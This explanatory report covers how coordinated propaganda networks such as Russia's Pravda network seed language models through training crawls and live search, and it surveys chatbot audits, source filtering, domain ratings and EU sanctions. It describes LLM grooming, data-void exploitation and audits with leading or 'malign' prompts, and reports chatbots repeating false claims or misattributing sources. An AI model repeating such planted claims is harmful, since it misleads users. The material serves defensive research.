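# Source filtering and retrieval-time checks against coordinated disinformation in language models

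## How coordinated websites reach a language model

A language model, the program inside a chatbot such as ChatGPT, learns to write from an enormous body of text, much of it copied from the web. It can often also search the web when it answers a question. Anyone who can publish very large numbers of pages therefore has some chance of getting their material into its answers. Source filtering is meant to reduce that chance by choosing which web pages the model may learn from or quote, based on where they come from.

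The publishers that cause the most concern run coordinated publication networks, in which one actor operates or supplies many websites that look independent but carry the same material. A reader who finds a claim on forty such sites may take them for forty independent sources. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) introduced the term "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) for publishing material in bulk so that language models absorb or repeat it.

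Most of what researchers know about such networks comes from Russian cases, especially one, but anyone can use the method. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) described 37 linked websites that promoted mostly Democratic candidates. Ten of the sites posed as local news outlets. No one has admitted to running the websites.

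### The Pravda network

The first public account of the Russian network was *Portal Kombat* (2024), a technical report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online. Its analysts began with one site aimed at France, pravda-fr.com, and found four similar sites aimed at Germany, Poland, Spain and the English-speaking countries, all built from the same template and hosted at the same server address in Russia. Shared technical traces then led them to 41 sites for Ukrainian towns, set up during 2022, and 147 older portals for Russian and Ukrainian localities, the earliest from 2013, bringing the total to 193. The older portals mostly covered sport, festivals and municipal news, with some praise of the war.

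The agency named the whole collection Portal Kombat, and "Pravda network" usually means the part aimed abroad. *Pravda* is Russian for "truth". The sites have no connection with the Russian media outlets of that name, according to *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

The sites publish only copied material. Software takes posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translates them and publishes them around the clock. The translations contain mistakes. For example, the site for Taiwan spelled BRICS, the bloc of emerging economies, as BRIKS, a transliteration of the Russian spelling. By March 2026, the five outlets that supplied the most material were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned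 Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

DFRLab also traced how a single story spread. In February 2026, a Belgian local radio station that mostly covers entertainment carried a short item claiming that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had told Belgium's prime minister in a phone call that the situation at the front was catastrophic. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported such a call. On February 3, nine Telegram channels and twenty Pravda sites spread the item in a total of eleven languages.

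The network's size depends on how one counts. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) gives the newest figures. The Finnish research company went through the archives of every site and collected 15,046,455 articles published between June 2023 and October 28, 2026, on 88 websites in 47 languages. About 18,000 more were appearing each day. DFRLab had counted more than 150 websites and more than 80 languages in April 2026.

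Part of the gap probably arises because one site can have several addresses. A domain is the registered name of a website, such as example.org, and its owner can create any number of subdomains, such as france.example.org. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project listed 182 Pravda domains and subdomains, but many redirected to one another, leaving 97 distinct sites. The group estimated their output by counting 48 hours of articles at ten randomly chosen sites and scaling up, which gave more than 3.6 million articles a year. It rightly warned that the sample had missed some of the busiest sites. CheckFirst's count for 2025 is 6.8 million.

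Few people read the Pravda sites. VIGINUM estimated that the five sites aimed at the West averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The American Sunlight Project found that the site for the United States had only 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. It also found that the median Telegram channel attached to a Pravda site had eight subscribers. The sites had no search function, their images overlapped or were misaligned, and scrolling sometimes failed.

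VIGINUM linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeni Shevchenko, in July 2025, but the sites continued publishing.

### Two routes into a model

Pages like these can get into a chatbot's answers through training, in which the model absorbs text from a stored copy of the web, often long before anyone asks a question. They can also get in through retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches web pages or stored documents at the moment of the question and answers from them. (Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.)

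Training runs roughly like this:

1. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers draw on, puts out about two billion pages in each monthly release. Whoever runs the crawler could skip a domain at this point.
2. The developer selects training text from the crawled corpus. Here it can apply an exclusion list, which is a list of domains whose pages it drops (also called a blocklist). It can remove near-duplicates, meaning documents whose text largely repeats that of another, and throw out pages that score badly for quality.
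3. The model trains on what is left. The text turns into small adjustments to billions of numerical weights, and no page remains in there to delete.

DFRLab argued in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that after the third step, the only real way to remove the material is to retrain the model, which is very expensive. Developers can tune a chatbot after training so that it seldom repeats the material, but this doesn't remove it from the model.

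It is hard to say how much Pravda text has reached models by this route. DFRLab found 37 articles from the network in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 English-language ones a year later. The English-language site is easy to crawl because it publishes a sitemap, a directory of its own pages. Still, 40,000 pages are very few among billions, and a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model.

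To look for traces of known articles in a model, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot tuning, each article's opening sentence and checked whether it produced the rest. The model completed, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times that year. It did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site from a different Russian operation, though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta may have filtered the site out, but this result doesn't prove it, because models tend to reproduce only text that appeared many times in their training data. The test also can't show whether models have absorbed Pravda articles, because this model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of those articles existed.

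Whether a coordinated website's articles reach a language model also depends partly on luck. Glassbridge, a set of websites run by Chinese public relations firms that spread state media, loads its articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, and the saved pages that DFRLab spot-checked didn't contain the articles.

Retrieval is quicker and leaves more places to intervene:

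1. The chatbot turns the question into a search query, and a search engine ranks pages for it. The engine can push a suspect domain down the ranking or leave it out.
2. The chatbot receives a list of results. Its operator can strike out any domain on an exclusion list before the model sees the pages.
3. The model reads passages from the pages that remain. The system can give doubtful ones less weight, or check whether five agreeing passages are really one text copied five times.
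4. The model writes an answer, usually with links. The system can attach a warning to a source.

When an operator adds a domain to the exclusion list, it disappears from the next answer, and the operator can reverse the change just as easily. Publishers can get new sites into answers just as quickly. The 37 American sites went up on September 15, 2026, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. They explicitly allowed AI companies' crawlers, and each had a plain-text file listing its articles. By late October, ChatGPT cited at least one of the sites in its answers to 19 of 37 questions from NPR. Google's Gemini cited none when given the same questions. NPR asked each question only once, so the exact share is unreliable, but the difference between the two is large. Google's ordinary search also kept the sites off its first page, so the difference may well come from how search results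 are ranked before they reach the language model.

Coordinated websites can most easily dominate results on obscure subjects. A data void is a query for which little reliable material exists, so unreliable pages fill the results. VIGINUM found one in 2023. A Google search for "France Ukraine" did not return pravda-fr.com among the first results, but a search for the odd string "leader palestine syndicate" returned it first. NPR found the same problem with five candidates for city councils in Michigan, for whom ChatGPT cited a network site every time.

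CheckFirst notes that some researchers think missing coverage explains chatbots' citations of Pravda sites better than deliberate manipulation does. The two explanations are compatible, because a publisher that puts out 18,000 articles a day on whatever is in the news will already have articles on many topics that few other sources cover when somebody asks about them.

Links from other websites help the Pravda network rank higher in search results, because search engines tend to count a link as a sign of trust even when the page around it is a rebuttal. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, counted 919 outside sites that linked to Pravda articles within a year (*Link by link*, 2025). It reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites among them and found that 81 percent treated the Pravda article as credible. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited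 on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on Wikipedia, across 44 languages. Such links make laundering possible, in which a claim passes through a trusted site and its origin no longer shows.

### Precision and recall

Any filter will let some network pages through and block some unrelated ones. Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of flagged pages that belong to the network, and recall is the share of the network's pages that the filter flags.

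Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 websites and 50 of them belong to a network. A filter flags 40 sites, 30 of them correctly, so its precision is 30/40, or 75 percent, and its recall is 30/50, or 60 percent. It removes ten harmless sites and misses twenty network sites. Loosening the filter until it flags 100 sites, 45 of them correctly, raises recall to 90 percent but lowers precision to 45 percent. Accuracy is not much use here, because a filter that flagged nothing would be right about 950 of the 1,000 sites.

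Recall also depends on whether it is measured in sites or in claims. By early 2025 the Pravda operators had moved most of their sites to subdomains of news-pravda.com, so a single entry on an exclusion list would cover most of the network's pages. That entry would not exclude the TASS article or Telegram post from which a page was copied, or a blog that repeats the claim, so its recall may be rather low when measured in claims.

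### What is known about intent

Researchers still disagree about whether the Pravda network's operators intended to target language models. The American Sunlight Project thinks they probably did. It infers this from the sites' huge output, tiny readership, pages too badly made for people to use, and search engine optimisation, which is aimed at automated visitors. It also notes that the network's first domain dates from February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. The group suggested that grooming language models could coexist with two other motives: saturating the web so that people and reference works come across the material, and repeating a claim across many apparent sources, because people more readily believe what they have heard before.

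The timing argument looks weak. The sites for Ukrainian towns that VIGINUM mapped used nearly the same template from April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the system was not created for chatbots, though its owners may have used it for them since. The tiny readership could also mean that the sites simply failed to attract readers. DFRLab describes a more ordinary purpose, which is to get around the EU's ban on many Russian state outlets by copying their articles to new addresses.

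None of this rules out grooming. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the German edition and concluded that they were meant primarily for chatbots, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. In April 2026, DFRLab judged that grooming was "almost certainly" the aim. Both conclusions are inferred from the network's behaviour, and neither rests on a document or statement from TigerWeb.

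Other people have made documented statements of intent. According to The Decoder, John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, told a conference there that the more diverse the information is, "the more it influences the training and the future AI".

*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg News report, examines 73 files leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. A planning document dated January 15 claims that 200,000 web pages had already been created for a project aimed at Germany. It also sets monthly targets to edit 100 articles for search engines and "train" six AI platforms on edited articles. An outside agency can't train another company's model in the usual sense, so the word presumably means putting text where the platforms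 will pick it up.

Most of the files carry no agency logo, but European officials and researchers told Baker and Bengani that they believed the files were genuine. The reporters also used historical internet address records to confirm that 42 websites visible in the screenshots had existed, almost all of them at one Russian address. The files therefore document the agency's aim of influencing AI systems. Whether it succeeded is unclear, because the page counts and targets come from the agency itself. The Bloomberg report does not mention the Pravda network, so attributing the same aims to TigerWeb would be a further inference.

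Another of the agency's proposals, dated April 14, was for a clone of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia. The clone would have Russia-friendly passages inserted into its most-read pages and a target of 5,000 daily visitors within three months. Baker and Bengani found three websites that fit the description, registered in January. The sites' internet provider suspended them on June 9, two days after the Armenian election.

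## How often chatbots repeat or cite network material

Filtering out a coordinated network's pages helps only if chatbots use them. Since early 2025, several groups have tested how often this happens by putting questions to chatbots and scoring the answers. Their rates range from 5 percent to about 70 percent, largely because they asked very different questions and counted different things. A chatbot can cite a network's page while calling its claim false, or repeat the claim without citing anything.

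### NewsGuard's audits

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 percent of the time.

NewsGuard tested each chatbot on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread, phrasing each claim as an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt of the kind a propagandist might write. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the claim, 48.22 percent debunked it and 18.22 percent did neither, according to the copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

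The chatbots linked to the network less often than they repeated its claims. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, and Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* reports 56 citations. Some of those links appeared in answers that debunked the claim, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. So at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim had no link to a Pravda site. Two chatbots showed no sources, so some of the 95 may still have drawn on Pravda pages. The others were probably based on other sources, and blocking a list of Pravda domains would not have prevented them.

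Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish the test's full prompts or scoring scheme, chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. According to flyingpenguin's polemical blog post *Haversack of RAG*, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question to fail the test.

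NewsGuard also regularly audits how often chatbots repeat false claims in the news generally, so those rates are not specific to Pravda or any other network. In August 2025, ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of answers, up from 18 percent a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, which NewsGuard attributes to live web search. If all the other answers debunked the claim, debunks also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Among the questions that chatbots did answer, the repetition rate worsened from 26 to 35 percent, far short of doubling.

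NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for January 2026 at a little over 28 percent, based on eleven chatbots and ten false claims. With only ten claims, each can move the rate by up to ten points, so the apparent improvement may not mean much. NewsGuard tested the same eleven chatbots again for the May 2026 edition, but the public summary leaves out the rate.

### Lower rates from other researchers

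Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on April 22, 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard's report. They gave 13 prompts to the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, they ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard. Three covered broad claims that major media had already debunked, and five closely followed specific Pravda stories that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked.

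Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim, and 34, or 8 percent, cited a Pravda site. The results differed widely between products. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 supporting answers. Copilot supplied nearly all the citations, so it cited the network in roughly three of every ten answers. An exclusion list would have changed many of Copilot's answers and hardly any of ChatGPT's.

Four of the 34 answers with a Pravda link used it to support the false claim. Of the other 30, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, while the rest presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one answer identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

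Two smaller tests had similar results. The broadcaster NDR asked chatbots 30 questions, and they cited the network as a source for two, according to Centrum.cz. Alena Radina (2025), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, tried some of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both dismissed the claims that Ukrainian Azov fighters had burned a Trump effigy and that Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, and linked to fact-checkers. Radina calls the test anecdotal. It also took place at least eight months after NewsGuard's audit, when a search for those claims would have returned many articles about the audit.

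### The Demos audit

The British think tank Demos ran a test using material from a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes how Demos researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, set up the foundation in 2021. It presents itself as a human rights group, but the EU and the United States have both sanctioned it. One of its claims was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

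The researchers wrote prompts in English, French and German and collected 3,000 answers from five models, made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. They scored 16.6 percent of the answers as serving the campaign because they either endorsed the story or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claim. The 30.9 percent should not be counted as spreading propaganda, because failing to describe a source is different from repeating its story.

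*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), a summary by the lead researcher, reports that 437 different links in the answers led to the foundation's material, spread over a group of sites that reinforced one another. This may be the more useful number for anyone building a filter, because blocking the foundation's own domain would have left the other sites in place.

OpenAI replied that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and was a version for developers, never the one people used in ChatGPT. Mistral also said that the test used its raw model, not its finished assistant. Both objections are fair, although other companies build products on such raw models. A source familiar with Anthropic mentioned the company's work against influence operations and said that its model presents a wide range of perspectives. That is a strange defence, because Demos marked a model as failing if it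 treated an invented story as one perspective among several. Google and xAI had not replied when the article appeared.

### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

These rates don't show whether people would have done better with a search engine, but NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) makes that comparison. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each, NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?").

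In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR also entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three sometimes show above their results. It then checked three things about each AI answer:

- whether it began by correcting the claim or the false premise
- whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point
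- whether it reached the right conclusion

NPR counted three yeses as a debunk and three noes as a complete failure. It called any mix "muddled" and did not count it as a success.

The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives on average. All six corrected the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

In its comparison with search, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often. That is a good result for the chatbots, because a search engine needed only one sound link to pass, and a real user would still have had to click on it.

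Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the narratives. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk them. DuckDuckGo's fell in between on both counts.

AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. Such sources appeared more often in Claude's answers that failed to debunk a claim than in those that succeeded. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that removing bad sources would improve the answers, because an obscure subject could lead to both the bad source and the bad answer.

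A chatbot's answer can mislead even when it includes a caveat. When the testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

Google disputed the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use. DuckDuckGo made similar points. Microsoft said that its answers are based on search results. The failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft stopped producing summaries, but that change doesn't address queries NPR didn't share. Meta said that it filters its models' training data. OpenAI pointed to its published rules, which call for reliable sources, and Anthropic said that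 Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond.

### Why the rates differ

Two more audits, which counted only citations, show how much the results depend on what researchers count. In *Talking points*, an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages and found sources tied to the Russian state in 18 percent of answers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), an American think tank, asked about conflicts around the world and found state-aligned material in 57 percent, as reported in AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026).

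| Audit | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| NDR, via Centrum.cz | Citing a Pravda site | 7% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| Demos, via Nilsson-Julien | Serving the campaign's aims | 16.6% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Citing a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
| NPR | Failing to debunk fully | about 25% |
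| Sadeghi and Blachez | Repeating a false claim | 33% |
| Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Citing state-aligned media | 57% |

Citation rates are higher when the list of sites counted is broader. The broadest lists include state news agencies, but many of their reports are accurate, and a chatbot may cite one only to report what a government claims. A citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited page. In a Washington University in St. Louis study mentioned by NPR, the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

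The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots cite these sources. In the ISD test, chatbots cited sources tied to the Russian state in just over 10 percent of answers to neutral questions and almost a quarter of answers to questions written to draw out pro-Russian views.

The choice of claims also affects the measured rate. According to flyingpenguin, NewsGuard used its three prompt styles on falsehoods about the Australian election in May 2025 and got 16.6 percent, half its Pravda figure. The Global Disinformation Index got about 70 percent in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by choosing questions that fall into data voids.

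Most of the tests were in English or other western European languages, so the results may make chatbots look more reliable than they are. The researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi asked chatbots seven questions about the war in several languages, according to Centrum.cz. The Chinese model DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers (29 percent). Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86 percent of the questions in English. Excluding outside websites would not fix a chatbot that its own operator censors.

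Live search can raise or lower the rate. It gives a chatbot access to both fact-checks and new propaganda, and it makes the chatbot less likely to decline to answer. Chance also affects the answers. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated a question to Gemini, its verdict on the false claim differed 17 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the other three chatbots' verdicts.

### An estimate of exposure

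All these audits use questions that researchers wrote, so they don't show how often ordinary users meet such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to estimate this for the EU and arrives at 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. It gets there in four steps:

1. It multiplies each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, taken from a 2025 Reuters survey, and treats the result as the number of monthly visits.
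2. It multiplies this by Ukraine's share of news searches, estimated from Google Trends.
3. It multiplies the visits by the average number of prompts in a chatbot visit.
4. It takes 18 percent of the resulting answers, which is the ISD's citation rate.

The group calls the total a conservative baseline, partly because the first step assumes only one visit per person each month. But other steps could make it too high. Google Trends measures a topic only against the other topics in the comparison, so a short list inflates Ukraine's share. The 18 percent includes answers that cite a Russian source to contradict it. It also includes answers to questions designed to bring out pro-Russian views, and using the rate for neutral questions instead lowers the total to just under 300,000. The estimate is probably best read as a rough order of magnitude. Even at face value, it amounts to about one such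 answer a month for every 900 people in the EU.

### Grooming or data voids

NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project see the citations as a sign that LLM grooming works. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain them better. They argue that if grooming had succeeded, Pravda links should turn up in answers to all sorts of questions. Instead, 14 of the 34 citations came from NewsGuard's narrow prompts, 20 came from the researchers' own very specific prompts, and none came from the broad prompts. The pattern is suggestive, but there were only three broad prompts, all in English and all tested on one day.

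Other evidence supports the data-void explanation. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

The two camps partly mean different things by grooming. Alyukov and colleagues mostly use it to mean influencing a model's training. Their audit provides little evidence about that, because a link in an answer shows what the chatbot retrieved, not what it learned. The low rate of repetition is still evidence against a large effect on training, at least for these claims. If grooming also includes publishing pages for chatbots to find, data voids are simply where it works best.

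Alyukov and colleagues counter that a publisher looking for data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, and that the Pravda sites don't. This is a fair argument against the idea that the sites target voids carefully, though they publish so many articles that some would still fall into voids.

A propagandist can also create a void by inventing an event, because no honest outlet has covered something that never happened. *Russische Medienfälschungen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that Google's AI summary presented a forged *Le Point* article as true three days after the forgery. On October 20, 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. By November 2, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Training a model takes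 far longer than that, so the tools almost certainly found these claims through live search.

Demos went further and argued that the people behind the Foundation to Battle Injustice had built its pages for AI systems to find. Miller's main technical evidence is that 98 percent of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. In response, the flyingpenguin post notes that a standard WordPress plugin adds the setting in question, max-snippet:-1, automatically, and that the Demos and Euronews pages about the audit have it too. Wannenmacher's article on Russian forgeries, published on a fact-checking site, also has it. The setting is therefore very weak evidence of intent. The post also points out that Demos never checked whether the models found the stories online or reproduced them from training data.

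On balance, the audits indicate that chatbots pick up network material through live search, mainly on obscure or newly invented subjects. Whether the publisher planned for this makes little difference to the chatbot's answer. None of the audits shows that Pravda articles have changed what a model learned in training, but Zuckerman's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* discusses research that does find such an influence from state media, mainly Chinese.

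An exclusion list can remove the network's page from a data void without supplying a better page to replace it. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines attach warnings to queries with thin results, pass those warnings on to chatbots, and work with reputable news organisations to cover neglected subjects before propagandists do.

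## Human ratings of domain reputation

Before a developer can exclude a website as unreliable, someone has to judge how reliable it is. Companies, volunteers, researchers and governments all publish such judgments. Many of them give each website a domain reputation score, a number or grade for reliability that applies to every page on the site.

### How NewsGuard scores a site

NewsGuard, the company behind several of the chatbot audits, names AI providers among the users of its ratings in NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*. It therefore sells a remedy for the problem its audits measure. Its analysts check each site against nine criteria, with these points as of April 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*:

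| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Publishes no significant amount of false or badly misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge, and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
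| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site all of the points for a criterion or none. If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks the owner for comment. A senior editor and the company's co-chief executives review the assessment before publication. NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60.

NewsGuard lists failing its first criterion as a reason for failing the second, so a site that fails the first loses 40 points in all. If it passed everything else, it would still score exactly 60 and earn the label "Credible with Exceptions", though in practice it would probably lose the points for corrections too. A site without advertising automatically gets the 7.5 points for labelling ads.

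In 2019 NewsGuard updated its ratings at least every three months, according to News Literacy Matters' *What is NewsGuard and how does it work?* (2019). The company now promises only "periodic" updates. Scores change. Fox News had a passing grade in 2019, but its score was 57 by September 2022.

### Other lists

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an independent website founded by Dave Van Zandt, grades factual reporting on a 10-point scale where higher scores are worse. Sites that score 7 or more are rated "low" or "very low", according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. MBFC also places each site on a left-to-right scale and counts strong political bias against the site's credibility. NewsGuard says it doesn't mark sites down for their opinions, so the two can disagree about a site that is accurate but very partisan.

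Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have debated repeatedly. They sort these into grades such as generally reliable, generally unreliable and deprecated (normally to be avoided altogether). They don't assign numerical scores or review grades on a schedule. A grade changes when editors reopen the debate, and sites that nobody has debated aren't listed. Researchers have also merged several of Wikipedia's lists into one. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a merged set of 3,935 domains.

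Some lists name good sources instead of bad ones. DFRLab reports that in Ukraine, civil society groups publish "white lists" of accurate media, while government bodies list outlets with clear ties to the Kremlin.

### Does the EU sanction the Pravda sites?

Sanctions lists, unlike ratings, have legal force. Two kinds of EU sanctions are relevant here. A broadcasting ban on named media outlets began in March 2022 with RT and Sputnik and later grew to cover 32 outlets, according to *Defending Democracy*, by the British defence think tank RUSI. An asset freeze covers named people and organisations, and forbids anyone in the EU to provide them with money or "economic resources".

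TigerWeb, the company that runs the Pravda network, is under an asset freeze. Its entry in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024) dates from July 15, 2025, and describes it as the operator of "Portal Kombat". The entry gives only one web address, the company's own Tigerweb.ru, so a developer who copied that address into an exclusion list would not block any Pravda articles. The decision also provides for its own broadcasting ban, but the list of banned outlets was still empty in March 2026.

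The older broadcasting ban may still cover much of what the Pravda sites publish, because they copy it from banned outlets. Three of the network's five main sources, RT, RIA Novosti and Lenta, are under the ban. DFRLab reported that TASS was not under sanctions as of April 2026, although its director general was.

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) extends the ban to new domains that a banned outlet controls or that somebody uses to get around the ban. In April 2026 the EU also added mirror sites, according to *Russian energy revenues, trade, crypto and military industries targeted in 20th round* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. A Commission press release quoted by the Irish outlet Gript described the targets as outlets "spreading the same content as listed propaganda media outlets". A Pravda page copied from RT seems to fit this description, but one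 copied from TASS or from an independent Telegram channel probably doesn't.

### What a sanction requires of an AI developer

Article 2f of Regulation 833/2014 forbids "operators" to broadcast content from the banned outlets, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" broadcasting it. The Commission interprets this broadly to cover search engines, caching services, social media and web hosts.

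In *Traugott Ickeroth* (July 2026), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) also took a broad view of who counts as an operator. The case concerned three people in Germany accused of repeatedly posting RT videos on a free, donation-funded website (Baldari, 2026, *Ban on broadcasting Russia Today*). The court held that an operator is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making banned content available to the public, regardless of whether they make money from it, how much they post or for how long.

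The Commission's guidance doesn't mention chatbots or AI training, so how the ban applies to them can only be inferred. A chatbot that fetches an RT article and summarises it for a user in the EU, with a link, does much the same job as a search engine, so its operator would struggle to explain why the ban doesn't apply. According to The Insider, Reporters Without Borders tested chatbots in June and August 2026 and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all reproduced material from sanctioned outlets on request, including verbatim excerpts, and didn't consistently mention the sanctions.

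The case for applying the ban to training is weaker, because saving an article in a training corpus doesn't transmit it to the public. A developer might still be responsible if the model later reproduced the article, as Llama did with RT's story about biological laboratories.

The Commission allows media to use extracts from banned outlets to inform their audience objectively. The same reasoning might cover a chatbot that quotes RT to debunk it, but the guidance doesn't guarantee this.

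A chatbot's operator might also breach the asset freeze by sending users to TigerWeb's sites, if the Commission's argument about a different freeze with similar wording carries over. The Commission argues that distributing a sanctioned person's content, even for free, can amount to providing an economic resource, because it gives them visibility that they can turn into money. The same reasoning would apply to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the EU listed on the same day as TigerWeb. According to Nilsson-Julien, all five models in the Demos audit cited the foundation favourably.

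Even a developer who wants to comply will struggle to find out which addresses to block. The EU bans outlets by name, and the Commission only links to some national regulators' lists of domains, which it calls non-exhaustive. Internet providers have the same problem. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian media still reach EU audiences*, they failed to block banned sites in 76 percent of tests in six countries. DFRLab found that RT registered a substitute address, swentr.site, within days of the first ban, and that the address still worked throughout the EU in April 2026.

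Some developers do use these lists. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe how Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, removed banned sites from the training data for a model covering 34 European languages. They cite Latvia's media regulator as one of the bodies behind the bans. The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text.

### Merging six ratings into one score

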